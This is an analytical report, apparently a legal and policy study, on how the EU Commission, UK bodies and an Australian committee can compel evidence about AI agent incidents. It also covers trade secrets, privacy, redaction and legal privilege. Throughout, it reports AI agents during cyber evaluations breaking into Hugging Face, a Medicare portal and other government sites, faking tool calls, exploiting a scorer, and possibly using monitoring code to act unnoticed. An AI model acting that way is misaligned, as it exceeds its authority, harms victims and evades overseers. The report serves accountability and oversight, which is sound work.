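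That answer may depend on how OpenAI built the internal research model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as beginning with its large pre-training run, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge body of text. Whatever the developer later builds from that run counts as the same model, before or after release. If the internal research model and a product on sale came from the same run, the Commission could argue that the research model was a version of a model already on the market. Courts do not have to follow the guidelines, but the Commission could easily ask OpenAI the factual question of which models it built from each pre-training run.

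Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also argues that the Act can begin to apply when a company deploys a system internally, or when somebody uses the system's output in the EU. Training and experiments before deployment remain outside the Act. The July runs were tests, so this argument would help the Commission only if OpenAI had also used the internal research model for ordinary work, such as writing its software. Even then, the Act's definition of putting a system into service refers to use "in the Union", and OpenAI does most of its research in the United States.

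The text favours OpenAI on the internal research model unless the European Commission can show a shared pre-training run. It favours the Commission on Sol, assuming that OpenAI had released Sol in the EU before the July tests. The guidelines suggest that switching off Sol's cyber safeguards for a test does not make it a different, unreleased model. Sol is also too new for the transition period, in which the Commission gives developers until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

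Only about 5% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, or roughly 35, ran on Sol. But they used the same package server, message board and scorer as the others and acted on messages the others wrote. To assess whether OpenAI managed Sol's risks properly, the Commission could reasonably demand the whole message board, the environment's settings, the alerts and the messages behind the July 7 restart. It could also test Sol itself, but it would have more trouble getting the internal research model's weights and training records.

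### The Commission's requests since August

The Commission sent its first formal requests under the Act on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked more than 30 companies about training data and copyright. Another asked developers about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The Commission did not name the recipients of the second set, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Mondaq describes these requests as legally binding.

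Virkkunen convened the scientific panel on October 9 to discuss the incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, used a Euronews story to report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic by October 17. Hardwareluxx, which also relies on Euronews, adds that the Commission had found the information volunteered by the companies insufficient.

The legal form of the October letters is not public. Hardwareluxx distinguishes a simple request from one the Commission makes by formal decision. Mondaq draws the same distinction, but only for AI systems that the AI Office supervises under another part of the Act, where a company need not answer a simple request. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models and requires the developer to answer. The Commission's use of the term "requests for information" suggests that the letters were Article 91 requests,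 which would make them binding. OpenAI could still have objected that the Act does not apply to its tests.

KultureGeek reports that the Commission sent two requests to each company and received both companies' answers on November 24. One of the two may be the August 29 request, since Punto Informatico lists closely matching topics for the October requests. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which European companies they had affected, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments.

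In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its unnamed sources suggested the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which is the Article 55 argument. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a finding against either company or, as far as is publicly known, demanded access to a model.

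### Access by agreement in the United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has had better access than its legal position would suggest. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, AISI could test Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, while the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a different model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission's powers were not yet in force, so both bodies relied on developers' voluntary cooperation, and their relative access could differ today.

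AISI has no statutory power to demand anything from a developer. The developer can choose which model AISI tests, how long the test lasts and what AISI may publish, and it can stop cooperating. An agreement to measure a model's abilities may not cover investigating an accident. Even after years of testing a company's models, AISI could have no right to see a transcript, an incident ticket or a staff message about a particular attack.

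Other UK regulators do have compulsory powers, but each depends on a subject other than AI safety.

- The data protection regulator can demand information, inspect premises and equipment, and watch a company process personal data. A 2025 law added a power to require people to attend interviews. To use these powers on the Hugging Face attack, it would have to show that the matter involved personal data that UK law protects.
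- Ofcom, which regulates online services, can require a company to let it watch a test of the service's algorithms remotely and in real time. An internal cyber evaluation is not an online service, so this power would not cover it.
- The Competition and Markets Authority can order some very large technology companies to carry out a specified test. It can do so only to enforce special competition rules for companies with entrenched power in a digital market.
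- Police can seek a search warrant for evidence of computer crime but, as in the United States, would need to suspect a person.

In the powers it gave Ofcom and the competition authority, Parliament has already accepted that a regulator may need a company to produce new evidence by running a test. A new AI law could borrow this approach. It would have to cover models that a developer has not released, or the UK would repeat the EU's main difficulty. It would also have to define an incident by what the model did, such as entering an outside system without permission. Developers would need to report incidents promptly and preserve records, and officials would need powers to question staff and order supervised tests. The law would also have to apply to foreign developers that sell in the UK.

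Developers might give AISI less informal access if they came to see it as an investigator. Parliament could reduce that risk by giving the compulsory powers to a separate regulator and letting AISI supply technical staff when needed.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

Australia depended on OpenAI even to learn that an incident had happened. On June 18, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public statistics on a portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI discovered this in August while reviewing past runs after the Hugging Face attack. It notified the government on September 10 by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. OpenAI says the agent was searching for answers and saw no personal health records.

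Even if OpenAI discovered the breaches on the last day of August, it waited ten days, twice as long as the EU code allows for a serious cybersecurity breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made them public later in September. OpenAI apologised, and SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported on September 29 that the company would send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee on AI.

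That officer, Jason Kwon, appeared in Sydney on October 6. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* gives the most detailed account. OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts before speaking to those affected. He agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. It was using about 7,000 specialised chips to review about 50 petabytes of data, costing more than US$500,000 a day.

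According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the committee that the notice was also late because staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. He said live monitoring of training had let OpenAI warn New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. If that is accurate, the earlier delay had more to do with OpenAI's monitoring and procedures than with any great difficulty in recognising a breach.

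The hearing produced useful testimony on who knew what and when, but it came from a company executive, and an investigator would want to compare it with the August tickets and messages. Anthropic also told the hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site. The committee had no obvious way to check either statement.

### What the committee could compel

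An Australian parliamentary committee can usually summon witnesses and order them to produce documents. Either house can punish a refusal or false evidence as contempt. An individual faces up to six months in prison or a fine of up to A$5,000. A company faces a fine of up to A$25,000, which is less than OpenAI was spending each hour on its review of past incidents.

These powers have little effect outside Australia. Kwon flew to Sydney by choice, and Sam Altman declined to appear. The committee could summon staff who live in Australia, or order a local subsidiary to hand over documents it controls. It could not readily force the American parent company to produce transcripts from its servers, and it had no power to test the model. Parliament could apply political pressure, which matters to a company that wants government customers and favourable laws, but pressure is more likely to produce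 a public apology than records that would embarrass the company.

The government had better evidence in the portal's access logs, which it could examine without asking anyone because it was the victim. Those logs could confirm what the agent requested, whether it returned and whether it saw anything beyond the statistics. But they may not have survived. OpenAI's email arrived 84 days after the breach, so an agency that kept access logs for 90 days would have had six days left to save them. Information Age's later report, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), describes delays in Canberra as well, based on government emails and texts.

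Australia also has a Cyber Incident Review Board, which can review serious cyber incidents, including attacks that use novel methods, to learn from them without assigning blame. It can demand documents for these reviews. It would be better suited than a parliamentary committee to a technical inquiry, though it too would have trouble enforcing a demand against a company abroad. The government set up a taskforce on the breaches and began to consider mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents. OpenAI said it would welcome mandatory reporting. A reporting duty would shorten delays like the one in September, but it would not give investigators the transcripts unless the law also required developers to hand them over.

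### What each can obtain without consent

The Commission has the strongest powers over a model on the market because it can demand both existing records and new tests. A developer that refuses risks a fine and possibly the loss of its European sales. The Commission is weaker at obtaining evidence from people and other companies, and some British regulators and an Australian committee can do more of this within their own borders. The table does not cover legal privilege or police powers.

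| Evidence | European Commission | United Kingdom | Australian parliamentary committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, prompts and harness code | Yes, for a model within the AI Act | AISI no; other regulators only under their own laws | Only from people and companies in Australia |
| Staff messages and incident tickets | Yes, if needed to assess compliance | AISI no; other regulators only under their own laws | Only from people and companies in Australia |
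| Testimony from staff | No; written answers from the company | AISI no; some regulators can require interviews | Yes, from witnesses in Australia |
| Records of victims and outside services | No | AISI no; some regulators can demand them | Yes, if they are in Australia |
| Access to model weights | Yes, for a model within the AI Act | AISI no; no clear power elsewhere | No practical power |
| New tests of a model | Yes, for a model within the AI Act | AISI no; limited powers in online safety and competition law | No |
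| Evidence about the internal research model | Contested, except where it also concerns Sol | No power aimed at unreleased models | No practical power over records in the United States |

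## Trade secrets, security and user privacy

A developer that receives a lawful demand may object that complying would expose trade secrets, help attackers or violate people's privacy. OpenAI has given each of these reasons for withholding something. To protect its intellectual property, it limited how much of the agents' reasoning METR could publish. It also restricted access to the internal research model for security, and fought an order to hand over ChatGPT conversations on privacy grounds. Each objection is reasonable for some kinds of evidence, but these objections mostly affect how an investigator should see the evidence and who else may see it. They rarely justify withholding it altogether.

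### What a rival could learn

Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because competitors do not know it and cannot easily discover it. The EU's test is very similar. A staff message that rejects a safeguard is not a trade secret just because disclosing it would embarrass the company.

Developers' trade-secret argument is strongest for chains of thought. A model's reasoning is expensive to train, and a rival can copy some of the benefit by training its own model on the text. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere greatly improved an open model's performance in mathematics with just 1,000 examples of reasoning from a Google model. The July transcripts would be a much larger collection, from a model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, and OpenAI could not make them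 secret again if they leaked.

Harness code can be valuable too. It would show a rival how OpenAI condenses long conversations and divides work among agents. It can also greatly affect performance, as two harness settings almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. Weights are the most valuable because anyone who has them has the whole model.

The trade secret argument is weaker for prompts and test environments. OpenAI describes its research prompts as generic, so it is hard to claim they are valuable secrets. ExploitGym is a published benchmark, and a rival would gain little from the network rules of OpenAI's research cluster. Training environments are more sensitive, because their tasks and rewards help determine what a model learns.

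Even an agent's name can contain information that a developer wants to keep confidential. METR calls one of the main coordinating agents "PHASEONE[big]" because OpenAI had METR remove the second half of the name as intellectual property. That half probably indicated the agent's token budget, since OpenAI also removed the budget figures from the report.

### Secrecy from the public and from a regulator

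A company does not lose a trade secret by giving it to officials who have a duty to keep it confidential. The law mainly restricts what the officials may do with the secret afterwards.

The Federal Trade Commission Act generally bars the FTC from showing outsiders what it obtains through a civil investigative demand unless the company consents. The material is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. A federal employee who discloses a trade secret without authority can go to prison.

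If a developer volunteers information to a federal agency, other exemptions from public disclosure may apply. One covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that this exemption includes information a business customarily keeps private, at least when the government has promised to keep it private too. Another covers law enforcement records whose release could interfere with an investigation. California's SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports from the state's public records law.

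Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone who helps it apply the Act, to protect trade secrets, including source code. The Commission can refuse a public request for documents if their release would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure.

These protections have gaps. The FTC can share material with other law enforcement agencies that promise confidentiality, and it can use the material in court, where the developer would have to ask the judge to seal it. The FTC also can't use the confidentiality rules to refuse a request from a congressional committee, although it must notify the company. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress, and members can't be sued for revealing in a hearing what they receive. OpenAI therefore had a better reason to withhold raw logs from the members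 of Congress who wrote to it than it would have to withhold them from the FTC.

Developers have already shared secrets with outsiders who have no legal powers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. Those companies chose to cooperate and could negotiate the terms, but a company that has shown its secrets to a non-profit under a contract can't easily argue that no regulator could be trusted with them.

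### The limit of thirty passages

OpenAI let METR read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, so trade secrecy did not stop METR from studying the agents' reasoning. But the public can read only 30 of the more than 100 raw passages in METR's private report.

Limiting the number of passages is hard to justify as a way to protect trade secrets. Another 70 short passages would be far too little text to train a competing model, and OpenAI could have removed any mention of a token budget or training method. Its best argument is that even short passages reveal something about training. For example, the published reasoning leaves out many small words, which might suggest to a rival that OpenAI rewards brevity, but the 30 passages already published show this too.

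METR put its paraphrases in curly brackets, noted many of OpenAI's redactions, and stated that OpenAI had made no others that were important to METR's conclusions. This is much better than leaving passages out without comment, but readers still cannot check a paraphrase against the original. For example, one agent noted that the board had not prohibited certain credentials, and its exact words might show whether it took this as permission or was looking for an excuse.

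The public has even less information after most incidents. Ezell and colleagues observe that AI incident databases usually lack chains of thought because contributions from companies are voluntary. A regulator with confidential access can read the chains of thought for its own investigation and then decide which passages the public needs to see.

### When evidence is dangerous

The records of the July attack show how to break into real systems. They include the flaws in OpenAI's package server, the malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal its credentials, and a technique for faking tool calls. They also contain other organisations' passwords and keys. Anyone who stole the records could use all of this. If someone published them, future models might also learn from them, just as the July agents took their ideas about the scorer from a published paper.

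Some kinds of evidence stay dangerous longer than others. A stolen password becomes useless once its owner replaces it. A patch makes an attack method less dangerous, although some organisations will keep running the old software. Monitoring code remains sensitive while the developer uses it, because an attacker or an agent could use it to work out which actions would go unnoticed. Weights may be dangerous for years, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. Prompts usually present little risk. A developer can therefore reasonably ask for a few days to let victims replace their credentials before it hands over transcripts, but this does not justify a delay of months.

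The security objection is stronger when investigators' own security is weak. On August 31, five days after publishing its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR (2026) described two security incidents it had suffered that spring. In March, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine behind a login page. AI had written much of the software, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login, leaving the machine open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for the key that METR used to pay for public AI models, and used about $600,000 worth of those models over three weeks.

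METR did not notice at first, partly because its own evaluations also use very large amounts of computing. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that might have raised suspicion, and it could not set a spending limit on the key.

In May, attackers who may have wanted access to advanced models began using agents to look for weaknesses in METR's public systems. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public transcript viewer. The database was supposed to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but some sensitive model data had got into it. METR took the faulty service down during the attack, then put it back online a few days later without noticing the flaw, which an independent researcher eventually found.

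METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and started monitoring for unusual use of its keys. But an inquiry like the one at OpenAI needs hidden chains of thought, which METR puts in its second most sensitive category of data, and information about developers' internal incidents, which it puts in the most sensitive. METR did the OpenAI inquiry on the company's premises, so it did not have to keep the main collection of transcripts on its own systems.

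A government agency could be an even more attractive target for hackers. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen records of background checks on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Each extra copy of the evidence also adds to the risk. If five organisations held the evidence and each had an independent 2% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 10%.

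Leaving all the evidence with the developer does not guarantee that it is secure either, since the July agents also read secrets from OpenAI's own cloud systems. The security objection is a good reason to keep a single copy of the most dangerous evidence in a well-guarded place and have investigators examine it there. For model weights, that place should almost always be the developer's own facility, where investigators can test the model without taking a copy.

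### Whose data is in the logs

Internal tests have no users, so most of the evidence about the Hugging Face attack doesn't affect customers' privacy. However, a developer can build training tasks from real conversations, and an internal run on those tasks may contain a customer's words. A regulator should ask whether the developer did this for the runs under investigation.

Logs of internal tests can also contain victims' data. The July agents copied private data and code from Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations during tests, so the transcripts of those tests may contain the organisations' data. A developer has a duty to protect this material, but victims often want an investigation and can agree to let investigators see it. The regulator should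 ask the victims for permission directly, because the developer has an interest in keeping the evidence private.

Users' conversations matter to an investigation when an incident happens in a public product, or when a regulator wants to know whether customers have seen the same behaviour. In the United States, the main obstacle to obtaining them may be the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally prohibits companies that offer communication or storage services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications. A private party in a lawsuit cannot obtain those contents by subpoenaing the company. A government agency usually needs a warrant, so an FTC demand is usually not enough.

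Courts have not settled whether the Act covers conversations with a chatbot. One argument against coverage is that the company itself receives the user's message, and the Act allows a recipient to consent to disclosure. Another is that part of the Act protects stored material only if the company may not use it for other purposes, but OpenAI trains models on many consumers' conversations. If the Act does apply, removing users' names may not be enough, because the Act protects the contents of messages as well as their authors' identities. The safest course is to ask the users involved in the incident for consent.

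The Act does not protect OpenAI's internal test transcripts, because OpenAI did not offer that system to the public. The Act may protect files on the outside services that the agents used. The Modal customer whose machine the agents took over could consent to disclosure. Consent is less straightforward for the agents' Organization 1 account, because if an agent opened the account itself, the provider may doubt whether OpenAI counts as the customer.

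European data protection law does not stop a developer from answering a lawful demand from a European authority, but it does require the developer to limit the personal data to what is necessary. US regulators would have more difficulty getting European users' data, because a foreign agency's order is not by itself a sufficient legal basis for sending it abroad. The developer would need another basis, such as an international agreement or an exception for legal claims. A US regulator could avoid much of this problem by starting with US accounts.

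### The fight over ChatGPT logs

A copyright case has tested the privacy objection more thoroughly than any AI safety inquiry. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers later joined. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles.

The publishers complained in January 2025 that OpenAI was deleting logs. Ona Wang (2025), the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, directed OpenAI in an *Order* of May 13 to keep logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered even conversations that users had chosen to delete, and OpenAI objects strongly to this in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. A regulator investigating a particular incident could usually avoid such a sweeping order by naming the accounts and dates involved.

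The second dispute was about how many logs OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI compresses old conversations and says it cannot search their text without unpacking all of them, so the two sides agreed to use a sample. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and settled for 20 million. The publishers then demanded the entire sample, while OpenAI offered to search it and hand over only the relevant conversations. In November 2025, another *Order* (2025) from Wang required OpenAI to give the publishers all 20 million, with identifying details removed.

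OpenAI (2025) made a strong case in its objection. The publishers themselves estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were likely to be relevant. The rest could include love letters, questions about immigration status and financial problems from people who had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI cited a 2010 appeal ruling that criticised a judge for ordering the disclosure of innocent people's wiretapped conversations without limiting it to relevant ones. OpenAI also pointed out that the Times had claimed a journalist's privilege over some of its own AI logs.

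Wang rejected these arguments. She found that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk once it had removed identifying details and a protective order restricted use of the logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists a third safeguard, the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million. It adds that even conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. Stein also rejected OpenAI's proposal to run the search itself, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

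OpenAI says it complied, but the dispute continued. *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reported on January 15 that Wang found OpenAI had removed far too much and ordered it to redo the work quickly. The publishers later alleged that about 19 billion automatic redactions had made the sample almost unusable. That would be an average of 950 per conversation. They also accused OpenAI of concealing two other samples, of 10 million and 78 million conversations. OpenAI denies the allegations. *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that Wang told OpenAI to produce 88 million logs in March. The two samples add up to that number, so they are probably the same logs.

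In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for "hiding and destroying evidence", according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). They said an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicted the company's earlier claims about what it could search. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied breaching the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search. The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early November. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on November 2 that the main copyright decision was also still pending.

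OpenAI lost the dispute over whether it had to produce the logs, but Stein's ruling came 20 months after the publishers' first request. By July 2026 the Times had spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies. A regulator with less money and an urgent safety problem should settle the sample size and redaction rules at the start, and check a small batch before the developer processes the rest.

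### How large a sample has to be

The publishers' demand for so many conversations was less excessive than it sounds. If a fraction *p* of conversations is relevant, a random sample of *n* will contain about *np* relevant ones. To estimate how common they are to within about 10% of the true figure, investigators need about 384 of them, so

*n* = 384 / *p*

If a behaviour occurs in 0.006% of conversations, the sample would need 6.4 million conversations, and at 0.001% it would need 38.4 million. The sample of 20 million was between these two sizes. For a behaviour that occurs in 1% of conversations, 38,400 would be enough. A regulator should therefore start with a small sample and ask for a larger one only if the behaviour turns out to be rare.

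The sample also has to include the conversations relevant to the incident. Anderson Kill, a law firm, notes that the 20 million conversations came from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out temporary chats, deleted chats and those of business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise. Many agents work for businesses, so a sample with the same exclusions could miss most of the evidence about an agent incident.

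Removing names does not always make people anonymous. In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with a number in place of each user's name, and New York Times reporters soon identified one user from her searches. People tell chatbots far more than they type into a search engine. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) criticised Wang for relying on anonymisation and noted that nobody had told the users. But if a developer removes every detail that might identify someone, investigators may no longer be able to understand the conversation.

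### Ways to give access

Investigators can examine sensitive evidence without taking a copy away, but every arrangement costs them something and gives somebody a chance to cheat.

| Method | Evidence it suits | What an investigator loses | Who could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site reading | Raw reasoning, harness code, attack methods | Time, preferred tools and the chance to check something later | The developer, by choosing the files or watching which ones investigators open |
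| Secure remote room: a locked-down system that investigators use from their own office | Large sets of transcripts, environment files | Freedom to copy files and add software | The developer, by altering files or watching searches; an investigator, by photographing the screen |
| Supervised queries: the developer runs searches or tests that investigators write | Model weights, very large archives | Anything the query does not find | The developer, by leaving out results or running a different model |
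| De-identified sample | Users' conversations | Context, and very rare events | The developer, by removing too much or choosing a favourable sample |
| Protective order: a court order that limits who may see evidence and how they may use it | Documents, code and logs in a lawsuit | Freedom to publish or share the evidence | A recipient, by leaking; the developer, by marking everything as secret |
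| Neutral expert | Code, weights, disputed redactions | First-hand knowledge of the evidence | An expert with ties to either side |
| Itemised redaction log | Messages, prompts and transcripts with a few sensitive details | The hidden words, unless a challenge succeeds | The developer, by giving false or vague reasons |

When METR visited OpenAI to read material on site, it saw reasoning that OpenAI would not have let it publish, and it could question nine researchers in some depth. But it could not search OpenAI's systems itself, and it couldn't repeat some experiments from its early visits with the fuller data available on its last. A regulator should agree with the developer in advance that its staff can return, keep their notes and have an independent party hold hashes of the files they read.

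A remote room would let investigators work for longer, but they should not store their work on a system the developer controls. In 2024 the Times accused OpenAI of destroying data on a machine OpenAI had provided for reviewing evidence. OpenAI says the Times had asked for a settings change, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive holding the Times's search results. It says the Times only had to run the searches again. Whichever account is right, an independent host and a nightly backup under the investigators' control would have prevented the dispute.

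Investigators who rely on supervised queries need a way to test the developer's honesty. When querying an archive, they can include a search that should return records they already have from a victim. If those records are missing from the results, either the search or the archive is incomplete.

For a model, investigators can use the July transcripts to check that the developer has loaded the right checkpoint. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and on average a checkpoint gives its own past output higher probabilities than another checkpoint does. The difference may be tiny for one token, but it adds up. If the wrong checkpoint gave each token a probability that was typically 0.1% lower, the total probability of 100,000 tokens would be lower by a factor of about

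1 / 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³

The developer must use the same settings as in the original run. A neutral expert should watch the calculation, because a developer willing to swap in a different model could also fake the numbers.

The developer should replace each name in users' conversations with a unique code and use that code wherever the name appears. Investigators can then tell that two messages came from the same person without knowing who it is. The regulator, not the developer, should draw the random sample of conversations.

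A protective order works only if everyone it covers obeys it, and the number of people it covers can grow. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objects to a separate order requiring it to give the 20 million logs to a group of authors suing it as well. If several regulators need the same evidence, they could examine it in one shared secure room instead of each receiving a copy.

The best remedy for excessive redaction is an itemised log in which the developer would state where each redaction is, how much it removes and why it was made. Lawyers already prepare similar lists when they withhold documents under lawyer–client privilege. Three invented entries show how a useful log differs from a useless one.

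| Place | Removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run 412, step 88 | One number | Token budget, which would help a rival estimate the cost of our tests |
| Run 412, step 301 | One access key | Still works; we will restore the passage when the owner replaces the key |
| Run 977, step 14 | 1,900 words | Confidential |

The first two entries give reasons that a regulator can assess, and the second includes when its reason will expire. The third covers a long redacted passage and gives no real reason. The regulator can have a neutral expert compare a random sample of entries with the original text. If the log has 1,000 entries and the expert finds that 10 out of 50 are unjustified, the log probably contains between 100 and 340 unjustified entries. The regulator should then have the developer redo all the redactions, and the expert should check a new sample before investigators rely on the result.

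## Legal privilege and the limits of compulsion

Confidentiality rules can settle most disputes about trade secrets and privacy, but they do not overcome legal privilege. A company can withhold privileged material even when a regulator's demand is valid. It can also object that the demand is too broad or has an improper purpose, and its employees can refuse to give answers that might incriminate them. None of these grounds allows a company to withhold the basic record of what an AI agent did.

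### Communications and facts

In US law, lawyer–client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer to seek or give legal advice. Work-product protection separately covers documents that a company, its lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect litigation. An opponent can overcome work-product protection for factual material, but not lawyer–client privilege, by showing a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get the equivalent.

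*Upjohn Co. v. United States* (Rehnquist, 1981) is the Supreme Court's main ruling on how attorney-client privilege applies to companies. Lawyers for Upjohn, a drug company, had questioned its managers about suspected payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The Court held that the privilege covered what these employees had told the lawyers but not the underlying facts, so the government could still ask them about the payments.

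Likewise, if the staff who advised on June 27 that OpenAI's evaluation run could continue later explained that decision to OpenAI's lawyers, a regulator could not normally demand the lawyers' notes. But it could question the staff about what they knew that day, and demand the alert and the messages they wrote at the time.

Legal privilege does not protect the underlying facts, which anyone may get from a witness or an original record if they can, but this rule does not give them access to the lawyer's file. People sometimes read the rule too broadly. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff who relied on it to seek the notes of a lawyer who had investigated her complaint.

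| Evidence | Lawyer–client privilege | Work-product protection |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript of an agent run | No | No; the harness would have recorded it anyway |
| Engineer's chat with colleagues | No, unless it passes on legal advice or collects facts for a lawyer | Rarely |
| Forensic report for counsel | Sometimes | Sometimes; depends on its purpose and use |
| AI-written summary of logs, made at counsel's request | Possibly, if the lawyer needs it to give advice | Probably, if counsel wanted it for an expected lawsuit |

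Sending a transcript to a lawyer does not make the original privileged, and neither does adding a lawyer to a chat channel. If an engineer asks the lawyer a legal question in that channel, the developer can redact the question and the answer but has to produce the rest.

Courts have decided few cases about AI-written summaries. In a 2024 copyright case against OpenAI, a federal judge in California treated the prompts that the plaintiffs' lawyers had written to test ChatGPT as protected work product, because they reflected the lawyers' thinking. The same reasoning would cover a lawyer's instruction to search transcripts for signs that staff ignored a warning, but not a summary that a monitoring tool writes about every run. In either case, the regulator can still get the transcripts and summarize them itself.

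Some courts protect a lawyer's selection of documents because the choice can reveal a legal strategy. A regulator should therefore request transcripts by date, system or content, rather than as "the transcripts your lawyers reviewed".

### Why forensic firms work for lawyers

OpenAI says its response to the Hugging Face incident involved outside lawyers and "third-party experts retained to assist counsel, including CrowdStrike", a common arrangement after a breach. Lawyers need technical help to advise on liability, and a company may investigate more frankly if it does not expect to hand the results to an opponent. For the best chance of protection, the law firm BakerHostetler advises that the contract include outside counsel and that the forensic firm work at counsel's direction.

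Courts have often found that this is not enough. Of the four decisions below, only the earliest protected the report.

| Case | How the forensic firm came to be hired | Who received the report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experian (2017) | Outside counsel hired Mandiant after the breach | Lawyers only, including a client's lawyers, who got a redacted copy | Protected |
| Capital One (2020) | Counsel signed a new agreement with Mandiant, for work it had already contracted to do | About 50 employees, the board, four regulators and an accountant | Not protected |
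| Clark Hill (2021) | Outside counsel hired Duff & Phelps two days after the attack began | Lawyers, some leaders and IT staff, and the FBI | Not protected |
| Rutter's (2021) | Outside counsel hired Kroll to find out whether a breach had occurred | The company | Not protected |

Guilford (2017), in *In re Experian Data Breach Litigation*, protected Mandiant's report on the breach from disclosure, although he accepted that Experian, a credit-reporting company, had a legal and business duty to investigate. He reasoned that Experian would have given the full report to its incident response team if it had been mainly for repairing the systems, but Experian had withheld it from them. He did not protect Mandiant's earlier work for Experian, or any work on the breach before the lawyers hired Mandiant.

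Capital One, a bank, had the forensic firm Mandiant on contract before its data breach and paid it from a fund for "business critical" expenses. After the breach, a new agreement put lawyers in charge but described the same services. The judge in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2020) concluded that the bank would have received much the same report without the lawyers. The bank complained that this reasoning would discourage companies from keeping a forensic firm on contract. The judge replied that a company could protect a report by using a different firm, scope of work or team.

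After a cyberattack, the law firm Clark Hill claimed that its usual security company had investigated for business purposes while Duff & Phelps worked only for its lawyers. Boasberg (2021), in *Guo Wengui v. Clark Hill, PLC*, found little evidence of a separate business investigation. Clark Hill had told its opponent that its whole understanding of the attack came from its lawyers and their consultants. The Duff & Phelps report also contained pages of security recommendations, so Boasberg decided that the firm had wanted technical expertise more than legal advice, and refused both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection.

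In *In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania rejected a privilege claim because of the contract for Kroll's investigation. The law firm BakerHostetler had hired Kroll, but the contract's stated purpose was to determine whether anyone had compromised the company's data. The executive who signed it testified that he was not contemplating lawsuits at the time and that Kroll would have done the work whether or not anyone sued.

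### The tests, applied to an AI incident

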